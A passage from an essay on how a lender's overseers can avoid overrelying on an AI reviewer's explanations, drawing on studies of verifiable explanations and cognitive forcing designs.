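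These results count against rationales made of persuasive prose, such as the three short clauses here. They count less against a record that makes mistakes easier to find. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos, Matthew Jörke and colleagues gave 731 people mazes to solve with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations did not reduce people's reliance on wrong answers in simple mazes, but explanations that made checking easier did so in hard mazes, where checking the answer unaided took a lot of work. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly argues from earlier studies that an explanation helps people who receive AI advice only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer.

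By this measure, most of the longer record should help. An overseer who runs the attached query and gets 3 per cent instead of 9 has found a mistake in a minute, without weighing any argument. A program could run the query and check the policy conditions and customers' figures, so the overseer reads only the failed checks and the three partly verifiable rows. Those three rows can still persuade the overseer without informing them, so they should be short.

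The order in which overseers see the material also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that forced people to think before relying on AI advice, for example by having them make their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people disliked the most effective ones most. The lender could show overseers the proposal, the evidence and the gaps, ask for their own verdict, and only then reveal the reviewer's. Overseers who dislike the procedure may look for ways around it, which is a good reason to save it for changes as large as the credit rule.

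The participants in these experiments mostly spent a few minutes on small tasks with nothing serious at stake. An overseer at a lender has more time, can search the lender's data and may lose their job over a bad approval. Any of these differences could make the overseer less easily swayed by explanations, but months of reading well-written approvals that turn out to be fine could do the reverse.
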